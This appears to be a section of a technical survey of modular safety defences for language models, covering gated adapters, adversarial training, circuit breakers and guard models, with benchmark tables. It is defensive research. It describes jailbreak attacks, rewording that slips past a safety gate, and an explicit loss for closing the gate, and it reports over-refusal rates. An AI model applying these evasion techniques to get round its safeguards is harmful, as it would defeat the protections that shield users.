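*SafeRI* scores the reply at every token, because a model may refuse a harmful request on one run and answer it on another, and the danger of an ambiguous request may become clear only once the answer has begun. Its classifier, a single linear layer with 8,194 parameters on Qwen3.5-9B, uses the latest hidden state from the model's final layer to estimate the probability that the reply is about to turn unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the adapter switches on for the next eight tokens. Each further estimate above 0.8 restarts the count.

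The pass that produces the risk score also produces the probabilities for the next token, so the adapter can act only on the token after that. To allow for this delay, each training example keeps the start of an unsafe reply up to just before its first clearly risky token, then adds a transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The classifier learns to recognise that boundary, and the adapter then learns to write the transition and what follows it.

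In a test that paired safe and unsafe reply openings to the same XSTest prompts, the classifier flagged 92.0% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of the openings it flagged were unsafe. Since both openings in a pair had the same prompt, the classifier must be responding to something in the reply.

One weakness is that the classifier was trained on hidden states from the frozen model, but while the adapter is on, the classifier has to use states the adapter has altered to decide whether to keep it on. This may be related to an odd result with a longer window. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average safety score was 88.88 with an eight-token window and 89.41 with the adapter permanently on. A twelve-token window should score somewhere between the two, but it scored 86.54, about the same as the frozen model's 86.56.

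*RISA* (2026) chooses an action based on both a hidden-state score and whether the model's initial response was a refusal.

### Gated and always-on adapters compared

*CLEAR*'s main results compare the frozen model, an always-on LoRA adapter and the gated adapter. The HarmBench requests contain no jailbreaks.

| Model | HarmBench ASR (%) | Harmful XSTest refused (%) | Harmless XSTest refused (%) | GSM8K | MMLU |
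|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, frozen | 32.25 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Always-on LoRA | 0.00 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| Gated LoRA | 0.50 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.46 | 63.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, frozen | 9.50 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 46.47 | 56.68 |
| Always-on LoRA | 1.00 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 38.21 | 54.52 |
| Gated LoRA | 0.00 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 41.62 | 55.40 |

On Llama, the gated adapter is almost as safe as the always-on one and scores 6.7 points higher on GSM8K. But the gate raised over-refusal on both models, and on Gemma the rate reached twice the frozen model's and more than twice the always-on adapter's. A gate is likely to open by mistake on XSTest's lookalike prompts, which are safe but resemble harmful ones.

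The MMLU column shows that the gate also fails to close fully on at least some exam questions. At g = 0 the gated model is identical to the frozen one and must get the same score, but Llama lost 3.1 points, slightly more than with the always-on adapter.

The gate may not account for all of the gain on GSM8K. The ablations don't include CLEAR's adapter with g fixed at 1, which would have separated the effect of gating from that of the adapter's training. Always-on modules also differ a good deal in how much they degrade responses to harmless inputs. In the same study, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with circuit breakers, which are always active, scored 76.35 on GSM8K and refused only 2.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, but its HarmBench ASR was much higher, at 15.5%.

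*SafeRI* shows a clearer benefit on average. On Qwen3.5-9B, the gated adapter barely changed the frozen model's general score, from 67.85 to 67.64, while the always-on adapter lowered it to 60.44. The gated adapter raised the safety average from 86.56 to 88.88, and the always-on adapter raised it to 89.41. On XSTest, which this study scores on both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, the gated model matched the frozen model's 90.50 and the always-on model fell to 81.33.

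However, individual test scores can change much more than the average. On the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, the gated adapter raised one general test score from 64.36 to 73.37 and lowered another from 70.76 to 66.14. The team always took the most probable next token, so neither score would have changed if the adapter had stayed off. The team also chose the threshold of 0.8 based on results from five tests used in the main evaluation, which probably inflates the final scores. Re-scoring also slows the model. On 20 harmful examples, the gated model took 8.9 seconds per reply, compared with 7.5 for the frozen model.

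Krishna and colleagues tested their side networks on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. They measured safety with StrongREJECT, which scores how far a reply helps with a forbidden request, and usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following:

| Module on Zephyr-7B | Cut in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on LoRA | 93% | 90% |
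| Small side network, always on, best blend | 45% | 91% |
| Small side network, gated | 93% | 98% |
| Copy of the last two layers, always on | 86% | 92% |
| Copy of the last two layers, gated | 83% | no discernible loss |

The small side network writes poor replies on its own, so without a gate its output has to be mixed with the frozen model's. With a gate, the operator can set λ to 0 for risky prompts and leave the other prompts to the frozen model. Some of the 93% may reflect poor writing, because StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless answers. The last two rows mostly avoid this problem because they use a copy of the model's own final layers, which writes well. In those rows, the gate lowered safety by three points and restored usefulness, as one would expect if the classifier let a few harmful prompts through.

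### Rewriting the system prompt without a gate

A module can also adapt to each prompt without a risk score. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The model represents these instructions as a list of vectors, one per token. For every request, a small trainable network changes those vectors, using attention to draw on the user's prompt. The frozen model then processes the changed instructions followed by the original request.

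Training rewards a fixed refusal to harmful prompts and a compliant reply to harmless ones. Another loss rewards separation between the two kinds of prompt in the frozen model's last hidden state. An optional loss keeps the rewritten instructions close to the originals, to preserve the developer's other instructions.

The team compared the network with an ordinary system prompt that asks the model to be helpful and safe. These are the refusal rates on JailbreakBench:

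| Model | Harmful refused, fixed prompt (%) | Harmful refused, rewritten (%) | Harmless refused, fixed prompt (%) | Harmless refused, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 33.3 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 96.7 | 30.0 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.0 | 90.0 | 3.3 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 83.3 | 100 | 13.3 | 10.0 |

The rewriting network made Zephyr and Phi refuse more harmful prompts, but also somewhat more harmless ones. It mostly stopped the Llama models from refusing harmless prompts. The test had about 30 prompts of each kind, so one prompt changes a refusal rate by about 3.3 points and small differences mean little. Sharma and colleagues also compared the network with a LoRA adapter by the gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. The network did better on four of the five models on JailbreakBench.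 On StrongREJECT's harmful prompts, it did better on one model, tied on another and did worse on three.

The first version resisted jailbreaks no better than the fixed prompt did. The team then added examples of 6 of their 16 attack types to the training data. They report that, with the retrained network, every model except Phi refused almost all jailbreaks, but refusal rates were lower in their wider test of 28 attack types. On the 22 types not used in training, the average refusal rate was 48% for Zephyr, 53% for Phi, 67% for Llama-2 and 73% for Mistral. Rates on the six types used in training were similar, so the training carried over to new attacks, but the network was only moderately effective on either set.

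Without the gate, the design still depends on reading the prompt correctly, but the rewriting network makes that judgement internally, so an operator has no score to monitor or adjust. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that letting user prompts influence the system prompt could create new vulnerabilities, though they expect attacks that exploit them to be hard to construct.

### What happens when the gate misses

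An invented example shows how much depends on the score. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request when its refusal score is positive, and that the adapter raises the score in proportion to g:

$$\text{refusal score} = -1 + 4g$$

The frozen model gives a dangerous request a score of −1 and answers it. If the gate detects the danger and outputs 0.9, the score rises to 2.6 and the model refuses. If an attacker rewords the request so that the gate outputs 0.2, the score is −0.2 and the model answers, as the frozen model would. The adapter is equally good in both cases, but the low gate output mostly switches it off in the second.

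The same point holds for attack success rates. For a gate that is either open or closed, let m be the share of harmful prompts it misses, a₀ the frozen model's ASR on those prompts, and a₁ the ASR on the prompts it catches. Then

$$\text{ASR} = m\,a_0 + (1-m)\,a_1$$

With a₀ = 32% and a₁ = 0.5%, close to the figures for Llama in *CLEAR*, a hypothetical miss rate of m = 10% gives an ASR of 3.65%. If an attacker finds wording that the gate always misses, m rises to 1 and the ASR becomes that of the frozen model. Better refusal training for the adapter would not prevent this, because robustness to such an attack depends on the gate and the frozen model.

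A defender can reply that the base model is often quite safe already. Without a module, Llama-3-8B-Instruct avoided harmful answers on about two-thirds of the plain HarmBench requests, and Gemma-2-2B-it did so on about nine-tenths. In the invented example, an aligned base might have a refusal score of 1 + 4g, which stays positive even at g = 0. *SafeRI* is designed for such models and aims to correct only their remaining failures. This argument is much weaker for a base like Zephyr, which refused only a third of the harmful JailbreakBench prompts even with a system prompt instructing it to be safe.

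It also assumes that the gate and the base model fail on different prompts. This may not hold, because the gate reads the base model's own hidden states. A disguise that keeps the base model from representing a request as harmful may also leave the gate little to detect. *SafeRI* reports one result consistent with this concern. The PAIR attack, which rewrites requests repeatedly, succeeded about equally often with and without the module on Qwen3.5-9B. Its success rate after one attempt was 20.00% with the module and 19.38% without it, and after ten attempts it was 25.31% and 24.06%. If the test set had 320 requests, which would fit these percentages, the differences are two requests and four. The result doesn't show whether the gate stayed closed or the adapter failed to redirect the reply. Testing the always-on adapter against the same attack would help settle that.

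A low ASR isn't good evidence that the gate can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, either. *CLEAR* measures this ability separately on four Qwen2.5 models. On the smallest, the half-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.78 and harmful prompts scored on average only 0.09 higher than harmless ones. The adapter was therefore nearly as strong on the harmless prompts in that test as on the harmful ones, yet HarmBench ASR still fell from 22.5% to 0.25%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.96 and the average difference was 0.24, but ASR was higher, at 2.0%.

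The gate may also receive inputs on subjects or in styles that were absent from its training. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) observe that the triggers of existing safety-steering methods, which edit hidden states to change behaviour, can be unstable across domains. Krishna and colleagues warn that a poor classifier could even reduce overall safety. They add that a separate classifier is easy to improve or replace, though this helps only once someone has noticed the failure.

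### An attack on the hidden states

*CLEAR* includes a test that its developers call adaptive, on Gemma-2-2B-it and 100 HarmBench requests. The simulated attacker leaves the prompt alone and adds a small disturbance to the hidden states at one point in the model. Over ten steps, an algorithm adjusts the disturbance to make a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" more probable, without changing any component by more than 0.001. The attack success rates were as follows:

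| Point of attack | Full fine-tuning (%) | Always-on LoRA (%) | Gated system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 47.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Middle layer | 35.0 | 48.0 | 7.1 |
| Final layer | 22.0 | 31.0 | 18.4 |

The gated system did best at all three points, though at the final layer it beat full fine-tuning by only 3.6 points. It also used an additional defence, which pulls hidden states back towards 128 directions typical of harmless prompts and pulls harder when the gate's score is high. The results therefore measure the combined effect of the gate, the adapter and this correction, and don't show how well the gate and adapter would work without it.

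The attack also doesn't target the gate. Its stated objective rewards only the harmful reply. An attacker who knew the design would try to lower the gate's score as well, for instance by minimising

$$-\log p(y^{*}\mid x) + \mu\, g(x)$$

where y* is the harmful reply and μ sets how much effort goes into closing the gate. Success would weaken the adapter and the additional correction at once. Until someone runs such an attack, the table is evidence about small disturbances in general and says little about deliberate evasion of the gate.

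This attacker isn't realistic, because anyone who can write to the hidden states controls the running model and could set g to 0. The test is more useful as a stand-in for attack prompts that researchers haven't yet found, since those also work by changing hidden states. But a prompt-only attacker can change them only through the choice of words, so the test's success rates don't carry over directly to prompt attacks.

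### Recalibrating the gate when the base model changes

A gate can also fail without an attacker. It is trained to detect risk from one particular model's hidden states, and a vendor may later replace that model with a new version. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how such updates affect a linear classifier of the kind used for gating. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze both classifier and threshold, and replaced the model with its updated version. Their main results cover 18 comparisons from 16 public model updates.

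In ten of the 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it fell by half or more, which made the classifier more permissive than its operator intended. AUC, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, barely reflected these changes and never moved by more than 0.0058. It depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds 0.3 to every score, the order stays the same, but many harmless prompts may now lie above the threshold.

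The study didn't test gated adapters, but the same kind of shift should affect them. *SafeRI* uses a fixed threshold of 0.8, so a shift in scores could change which prompts switch the adapter on. *CLEAR* uses the score itself as the adapter's strength, so a shift would strengthen or weaken the adapter on every prompt. Even if the adapter still fitted the new model, its gate would need checking.

The rate at which the gate flags harmless prompts is easy to restore after a model update. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that the gate again flagged 1% of them. This restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study, without any new labels. To find out how many harmful prompts the gate still catches, the operator also needs to run labelled harmful prompts through the updated model.

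## Training the module against attacks

Refusal training uses prompts collected in advance, but attackers can keep searching for other prompts that still work on the finished module. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches at each step for an input that makes the current module fail, and the module then trains on that input.

### The inner search and the outer update

For a LoRA adapter, the objective is

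$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\left(x+\delta,\;y;\;W+\tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)\right]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over training examples. The inner part, the maximum, is the attack. It keeps the module fixed and looks for the disturbance δ, of size at most ε, that causes the highest loss. The outer part, the minimum, is the training. It takes that disturbance as given and changes A and B so that the model does better in spite of it. The two steps alternate, so each search faces the latest version of the module. The frozen weights W enter both calculations, but neither step changes them.

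In a chatbot, the search is usually for the disturbance δ that makes a chosen harmful reply most probable. The update then makes a refusal more probable under the same disturbance.

Most of the computation goes into searching for δ. If δ has to be text, the algorithm must choose among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to fill ten positions, and the algorithm has to try many of them because it can't move gradually from one token to another. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. If δ is instead a change to these vectors, a single backward pass through the model computes which way to adjust every number in them. The same method works for changes to activations deeper in the model.

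*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) compares the computation its method uses with that of R2D2, an earlier method that searches over text. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to make one adversarial example, while the paper's method needs 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, 299 times as many as the more compute-intensive of the paper's two algorithms.

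The drawback of searching over vectors is that the search covers different inputs from the ones an attacker can use. Most of the perturbed vectors don't correspond to any text, so the module may learn to resist attacks that can't be written as prompts. Completely rewriting a request can also change its vectors by much more than ε, which puts the new version outside the search. Tests are needed to show whether protection against small changes in the vectors carries over to real prompts.

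### Continuous adversarial training and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues ran that test on five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They attached LoRA adapters to all the linear layers and trained them with two algorithms. The first, continuous adversarial training (CAT), has three terms:

$$L_{\text{CAT}} = -\log p(y^+\mid x+\delta) + \log p(y^-\mid x+\delta) - \log p(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the safe reply y⁺ more probable under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply y⁻ less probable. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, with prompts x_u and replies y_u, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. Each harmful example came with seven ordinary ones. The team capped the first two terms because models trained too far on the second generally stopped answering harmless requests.

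The second algorithm, CAPO, adapts a relative of DPO to disturbed inputs:

$$L_{\text{CAPO}} = \left(\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The original model p₀ sees the prompt without the disturbance. With β = 0.25, the last term is 2, so the loss is lowest when the odds of safe over harmful are e², or about 7.4, times what the original model gave without an attack. The loss rises beyond that, which discourages the model from drifting further. This let the team leave out the ordinary conversations.

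The team tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. To measure over-refusal, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench, such as "Tell me a story". AutoDAN, like GCG and PAIR, is an automated text attack. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

| Model and training | GCG ASR (%) | AutoDAN ASR (%) | PAIR ASR (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | MT-Bench |
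|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.14 |
| CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 7.39 |
| CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.53 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 5.76 |
| CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 4.64 |
| CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 6.74 |
| CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.81 |

Training on disturbed vectors protected against text attacks, but unevenly. CAT sharply reduced GCG's success on all three models, but PAIR's rewritten requests worked as well as before on Phi and almost as well on Mistral. This would be expected if rewriting moves the vectors outside the region the search covers. CAPO did much better against PAIR on Phi. On Mistral, it cut PAIR's success to 7.5%, but the model then answered only about 64% of the harmless requests.

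The inner search accounts for most of the gain. Training Gemma and Phi with the same preference loss but no attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, or one request. A single search step worked about as well as ten. On Gemma, one-step CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points and ten-step CAPO lowered it by 52.5, though the one-step version reduced capability test scores slightly more.

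The vector attack takes less compute than GCG, but the evidence that it can stand in for GCG is weaker than it looks. Across several versions of Gemma, the losses under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.0075, which together imply that only four models were compared.

The study also found a flaw in how researchers had measured usefulness. Standard exams usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, while safety tests include it. A model can therefore refuse too much in conversation and still do well on exams. Xhonneux and colleagues asked their models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template included. The original Zephyr-7B refused none of them, the CAT version refused 217, and a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 refused 308. The R2D2 model also answered only 42.5% of the harmless commands. Its refusals depended much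 more on the grammatical form of a request than on its content.

Later results for CAT vary widely. Gu and colleagues found that it added little safety and made the model much less useful. In a 2026 comparison of text classifiers (discussed below with low-rank corrections), CAT cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 8% on one model but only from 99% to 35% on another. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that their method has many settings that need careful tuning, which may explain part of the variation.

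### Circuit breakers and SafeReAct

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024, also as LoRA adapters, and dropped the inner search. One loss pushes the hidden states for harmful material away from their original values, and a second holds those for ordinary material in place. The method is attractive because the training doesn't depend on a particular attack. If the internal states needed to write a harmful answer no longer work, it shouldn't matter which prompt led to them.

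Tests by other teams gave mixed results. Circuit breakers were the safest of the three training methods that Gu and colleagues started from on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *CLEAR* reports a much higher ASR for circuit breakers on the same model, even on plain requests. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) applied circuit breakers to four reasoning models and judged that the method helped only one.

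The same team proposes an alternative, SafeReAct, that keeps the LoRA adapter and the focus on hidden states but changes the target. It pulls the hidden states towards those of a safer version of the same model. The safer version comes from pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score each weight by its size times the strength of the signal that reaches it, once on reasoning problems and once on safety examples.
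2. Remove the weights that score highly on reasoning but not on safety. The pruned model reasons badly but refuses harmful requests more often.
3. Run harmful requests through the pruned model, followed by a reminder not to produce harmful content, and record its hidden states at every fifth layer.
4. Train a rank-16 adapter on the original, unpruned model so that its hidden states on harmful requests match the recorded ones.

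With h for the adapted model's hidden states, h_safe for the pruned model's and h₀ for the original model's, the loss at step t of T is

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\lVert h(x_{\text{harm}}) - h_{\text{safe}}(x_{\text{harm}})\rVert + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\lVert h(x_{\text{keep}}) - h_0(x_{\text{keep}})\rVert$$

Here α sets the overall weight of the loss and is not the LoRA scaling constant. Training starts with all the weight on safety and ends with equal weight on safety and on preserving the model's behaviour on ordinary reasoning problems (x_keep). It requires only prompts, not written refusals, and takes 300 steps on one GPU.

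The percentages below show how often the models gave harmful answers to JailbreakBench requests and correct answers on GSM8K. Three of the models are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, circuit breakers | Harmful, SafeReAct | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, circuit breakers | GSM8K, SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 33 | 2 | 0 | 88 | 85 | 87 |
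| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 45 | 47 | 1 | 92 | 92 | 91 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 | 41 | 0 | 93 | 85 | 91 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 23 | 17 | 0 | 94 | 86 | 94 |

SafeReAct also worked outside mathematics. On a medical version of Llama-3-8B, harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%, and its score on a medical exam fell from 77% to 74%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by no more than two points on the models tested.

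Li and colleagues suspect that circuit breakers failed on the Qwen-based models because those models write in a different style from the replies used in circuit-breaker training. If so, training data in each model's own style might fix the method, and the table shows a failure of one implementation more than of the idea. SafeReAct's near-zero figures on JailbreakBench may slightly understate the rate of harmful answers, since the team used that test to choose how much to prune. However, the team did not use AdvBench to choose pruning settings, and harmful answers there were also 0% or 1%.

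The team tested SafeReAct on JailbreakBench's harmful requests without jailbreaks, and the method has no inner search. The results are evidence that a small adapter can restore refusals that later training had suppressed, but they don't show how well those refusals hold up against someone trying to get around them.

### A low-rank correction for disturbed activations

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) brings back the inner search. It builds on latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the hidden states in a middle layer instead of the embeddings. The study uses language models turned into classifiers for three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, detecting spam, and checking whether two passwords match. None of the tasks involves refusal. An attack adds ten tokens to the end of a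 text and succeeds if it turns a correct classification into a wrong one.

The module uses representation fine-tuning (ReFT) to edit the hidden state h at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Mh + b - Rh)$$

The r rows of R are directions in the space of hidden states, at right angles to one another. The product Rh gives the components of h along those directions. The module replaces these components with the learned values Mh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. At rank 64 on Llama-3.1-8B, R and M have 64 × 4,096 entries each, so the module has about 524,000 parameters, or 0.0066% of the model.

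Training minimises the loss on clean text plus the loss under the worst disturbance the search finds. The search disturbs the hidden states of the last 20 tokens, and the module has to correct them at the same layer or a later one.

**Why correcting the last token fails.** The classifier reads its answer from the last token's vector, so it seems natural to correct only that one. But the layer after the module has an attention block, where the last token collects information from all the earlier ones. If the attack has disturbed those tokens too, the damage comes back. He and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error in what the last token collects:

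$$\lVert \hat{o}_T - o_T\rVert \;\ge\; \Big\lVert \sum_{t<T} a_t W_V \Delta_t \Big\rVert - E_{\text{attn}} - E_T$$

Δ_t is the uncorrected disturbance of token t, a_t is the share of attention that the last token gives it, and W_V is the matrix that determines what attention passes on. E_attn covers the effect of changed attention shares, and E_T is the error remaining at the last token itself. Suppose the last token gives a 10% share to each of four disturbed tokens, and each disturbance adds 5 to the same component of what that token passes on. The last token then receives an error of 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2, even if the module had restored it perfectly and the attention shares stayed the same. The bound doesn't always guarantee a leak, because the two subtracted terms may be larger than the first.

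**A shared correction.** The remedy is to apply one module, with the same R, M and b, to every token in a window at the end of the text. If it brings each vector in the window back to within a distance ε′ of its clean value, the error that reaches the last token is at most

$$\varepsilon'\,(c_1 + c_2 \ell)$$

where ℓ is the length of the window and c₁ and c₂ depend on the model. The condition is demanding. A rank-64 module can't undo any part of a disturbance that lies outside its 64 directions, so ε′ is small only if the harmful disturbances mostly fall within them. The theorem shows that a window can work and leaves it to experiment whether it does.

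On Pythia-1.4B with film reviews, widening the window from one token to 20 lowered GCG's success rate from 61% to 26% without changing accuracy on clean text. The module worked much worse in a late layer than in an early or middle one, because by then the disturbance has spread through many layers and a small correction is unlikely to remove it.

Rank mattered even more. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 94% of the time at rank 4, 87% at rank 16, 56% at rank 32 and 15% at rank 64. Gu and colleagues also found that higher ranks helped when they trained against attacks. Higher rank probably helps because the search can move to any direction the module leaves open.

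**The surrogate.** A smaller module does little to reduce the cost of the inner search, which still has to run the whole model forwards and backwards eight times per example. That takes about two-thirds of LAT's computation. He and colleagues therefore run the search on a cut-down copy of the model, called a surrogate, and then apply the disturbance that it finds to the full model for the training update. To build the surrogate, they score each neuron j in the MLP blocks:

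$$s_j = \sum \left| a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

Each neuron's score is its activation a_j multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to that activation, summed over a sample of clean text. The product roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were off. The surrogate leaves out the 25% of neurons with the lowest scores.

The choice of which neurons to remove was critical. On Pythia, the surrogate cut the computation per training step by about 20% but raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. When the team removed a random 25% of neurons instead, the finished module was almost useless, and GCG succeeded 95% of the time. Removing half the neurons by score gave a success rate of 89%. With a bad surrogate, the module trains against disturbances that work on the surrogate but not on the full model.

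The table below compares the complete method with training that changes all the weights and with CAT on a LoRA adapter. The team tested each model on 100 film reviews, using GCG and a simpler attack that tries random tokens. Computation is in trillions of operations per training step.

| Classifier and defence | GCG ASR (%) | Random-token ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
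| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 97 | 93 | 98 | – |
| LAT, all weights | 2 | 0 | 95 | 167.0 |
| CAT, LoRA | 8 | 1 | 98 | 184.5 |
| Low-rank module | 15 | 5 | 98 | 139.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 99 | 98 | 100 | – |
| LAT, all weights | 10 | 6 | 95 | 66.4 |
| CAT, LoRA | 35 | 3 | 97 | 75.9 |
| Low-rank module | 26 | 38 | 98 | 39.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B, none | 97 | 73 | 97 | – |
| LAT, all weights | 14 | 1 | 96 | 28.6 |
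| CAT, LoRA | 19 | 4 | 98 | 32.2 |
| Low-rank module | 33 | 14 | 94 | 19.6 |

The module removed most of the vulnerability, but full LAT was safer in every comparison. Between two and eight times as many GCG attacks succeeded against the module as against full LAT. Training the module took 16% to 41% less computation per step, with an average saving of 29.6%. The memory saving was larger. In a separate measurement on Qwen2.5-3B, peak memory fell from 56.4 GB to 14.8 GB, which could decide whether a team can run the training. The speed gain on that model was 12.7% per step, smaller than the reduction in computation suggests.

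On the other two tasks, which the team ran only on Pythia, the order changed. On spam, GCG attacks succeeded 8% of the time against the module and 29% against full LAT. On passwords, attacks succeeded 52% of the time against the module, 88% against LAT and only 4% against R2D2. The password texts are 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens make up a large part of the input. R2D2 trains on real attack text, and here the search for that text was clearly worth the extra computation.

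The Qwen results show that GCG can understate a model's vulnerability. GCG uses the model's gradients to guide its search, so it should normally do better than random guessing, but random tokens succeeded 38% of the time and GCG only 26%. The true vulnerability to ten added tokens is therefore at least 38%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the random attack had 500 attempts per text and GCG had ten rounds of 128 candidates. He and colleagues suggest that the random tokens exploited a bias towards positive classifications that GCG had not fully exposed.

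### Gamma-Guard

A classifier that resists attack can serve as a guardrail model, or guard model. Many guard models are language models, and jailbreaks can fool them too. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) adds residual adapters to existing guard models, one directly after the embeddings and others at intervals through the model. Each adapter's output is initially multiplied by zero, so the guard at first behaves as before. A short round of adversarial training then teaches the adapters to clean up disturbed embeddings.

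Lv and colleagues report that accuracy on attacked inputs rose from below 5% to 95%, with less than 0.1% extra parameters and 2% more delay. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by eight percentage points. This is a serious drawback for a guard model, since most of what it screens isn't an attack. If the drop were the same in deployment, a service that screens 10,000 ordinary inputs a day would get about 800 more of them wrong. An operator could limit these errors by using the adapters only where attacks are likely, but would then need a way to recognise those cases.

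### Attacks designed for the defence

Training against one search procedure and testing against another is better than testing on a fixed list of prompts. It still leaves out adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs specifically for the module.

Xhonneux and colleagues came closest to testing this. They ran other researchers' "simple adaptive attack", which succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini and on none against the CAT and CAPO versions. But they used the published commands, which predate both algorithms, and the attack had been adapted to other models. The 0% success rate therefore doesn't show that an attack adapted to the CAT and CAPO versions would fail.

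They also removed the limit ε, so the vector attack could change the embeddings by any amount. The attack then defeated every model in that check, including the adversarially trained ones. This is partly reassuring, because some defences appear strong only by making the gradients useless to the attacker, and here the gradients still worked. It also shows that the training protects a region around each prompt but doesn't remove the harmful behaviour. An attacker who can only write prompts can't edit embeddings directly, but might find wording that falls outside the region.

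He and colleagues let GCG calculate its gradients through the module, so the attack took the defence into account. They leave two harder tests to future work: attacks that exploit the position of the window or the layer of the module, and attacks that use more computation. More computation could matter a good deal, because their version of GCG tried 1,280 candidates per text, while Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a full GCG attack on a chatbot takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

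These figures will probably get worse under stronger testing. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published in October 2025, examined published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some based on training. The team broke most of them by adapting its attacks to each one, although the original tests of many had found attack success rates close to zero. Those tests had mostly used fixed prompts or attacks that were only weakly adapted to the particular defence.

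Adversarial training still has value. CAT and CAPO made several existing attacks fail, and an attacker who has to design a new one has more work to do. But the low attack success rates in the tables are best read as lower bounds on how often a determined attacker would succeed, because a better search can only find more failures. How far the true rates are above these bounds is unknown for all of these modules.

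A model trained to resist one kind of attack can also be more vulnerable to another. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign-8B to resist prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material the model is asked to process. A different attack succeeded against it 39.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% for its base model. Developers who train a module against one attack therefore need to test the model with and without it on other attacks before deploying it.

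## Reusing one module on many fine-tunes of the same base

An organisation that adopts an open model usually fine-tunes several versions of it, such as one for legal questions, one for customer chats and one for code, and may fine-tune again whenever new data comes in. Any of these runs can weaken the model's refusals, even if the data is harmless, and repeating the safety training after each one takes time, computation and labelled examples. With a reusable module, the developer would do the safety training once, for the base model, and add the same file to every derivative (any model fine-tuned from that base).

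### Why a shared base helps

Suppose that fine-tuning for task i changes a weight matrix from W to W + T_i, and that a safety module built on the base adds S. A derivative keeps the shapes of the base's matrices, so the two updates simply add up:

$$W_i' = W + T_i + S$$

Adding the safety module S leaves the task update intact. Matching shapes make the addition possible, but S will have the same effect only if the directions it reads and writes mean roughly the same thing in the fine-tuned model as in the base.

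In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) examined public models on Hugging Face. For each model, they found the direction in a middle layer that separates harmful from harmless requests and compared it with the corresponding direction in the official chat version. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 for four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.18 to 1.00 for eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B.

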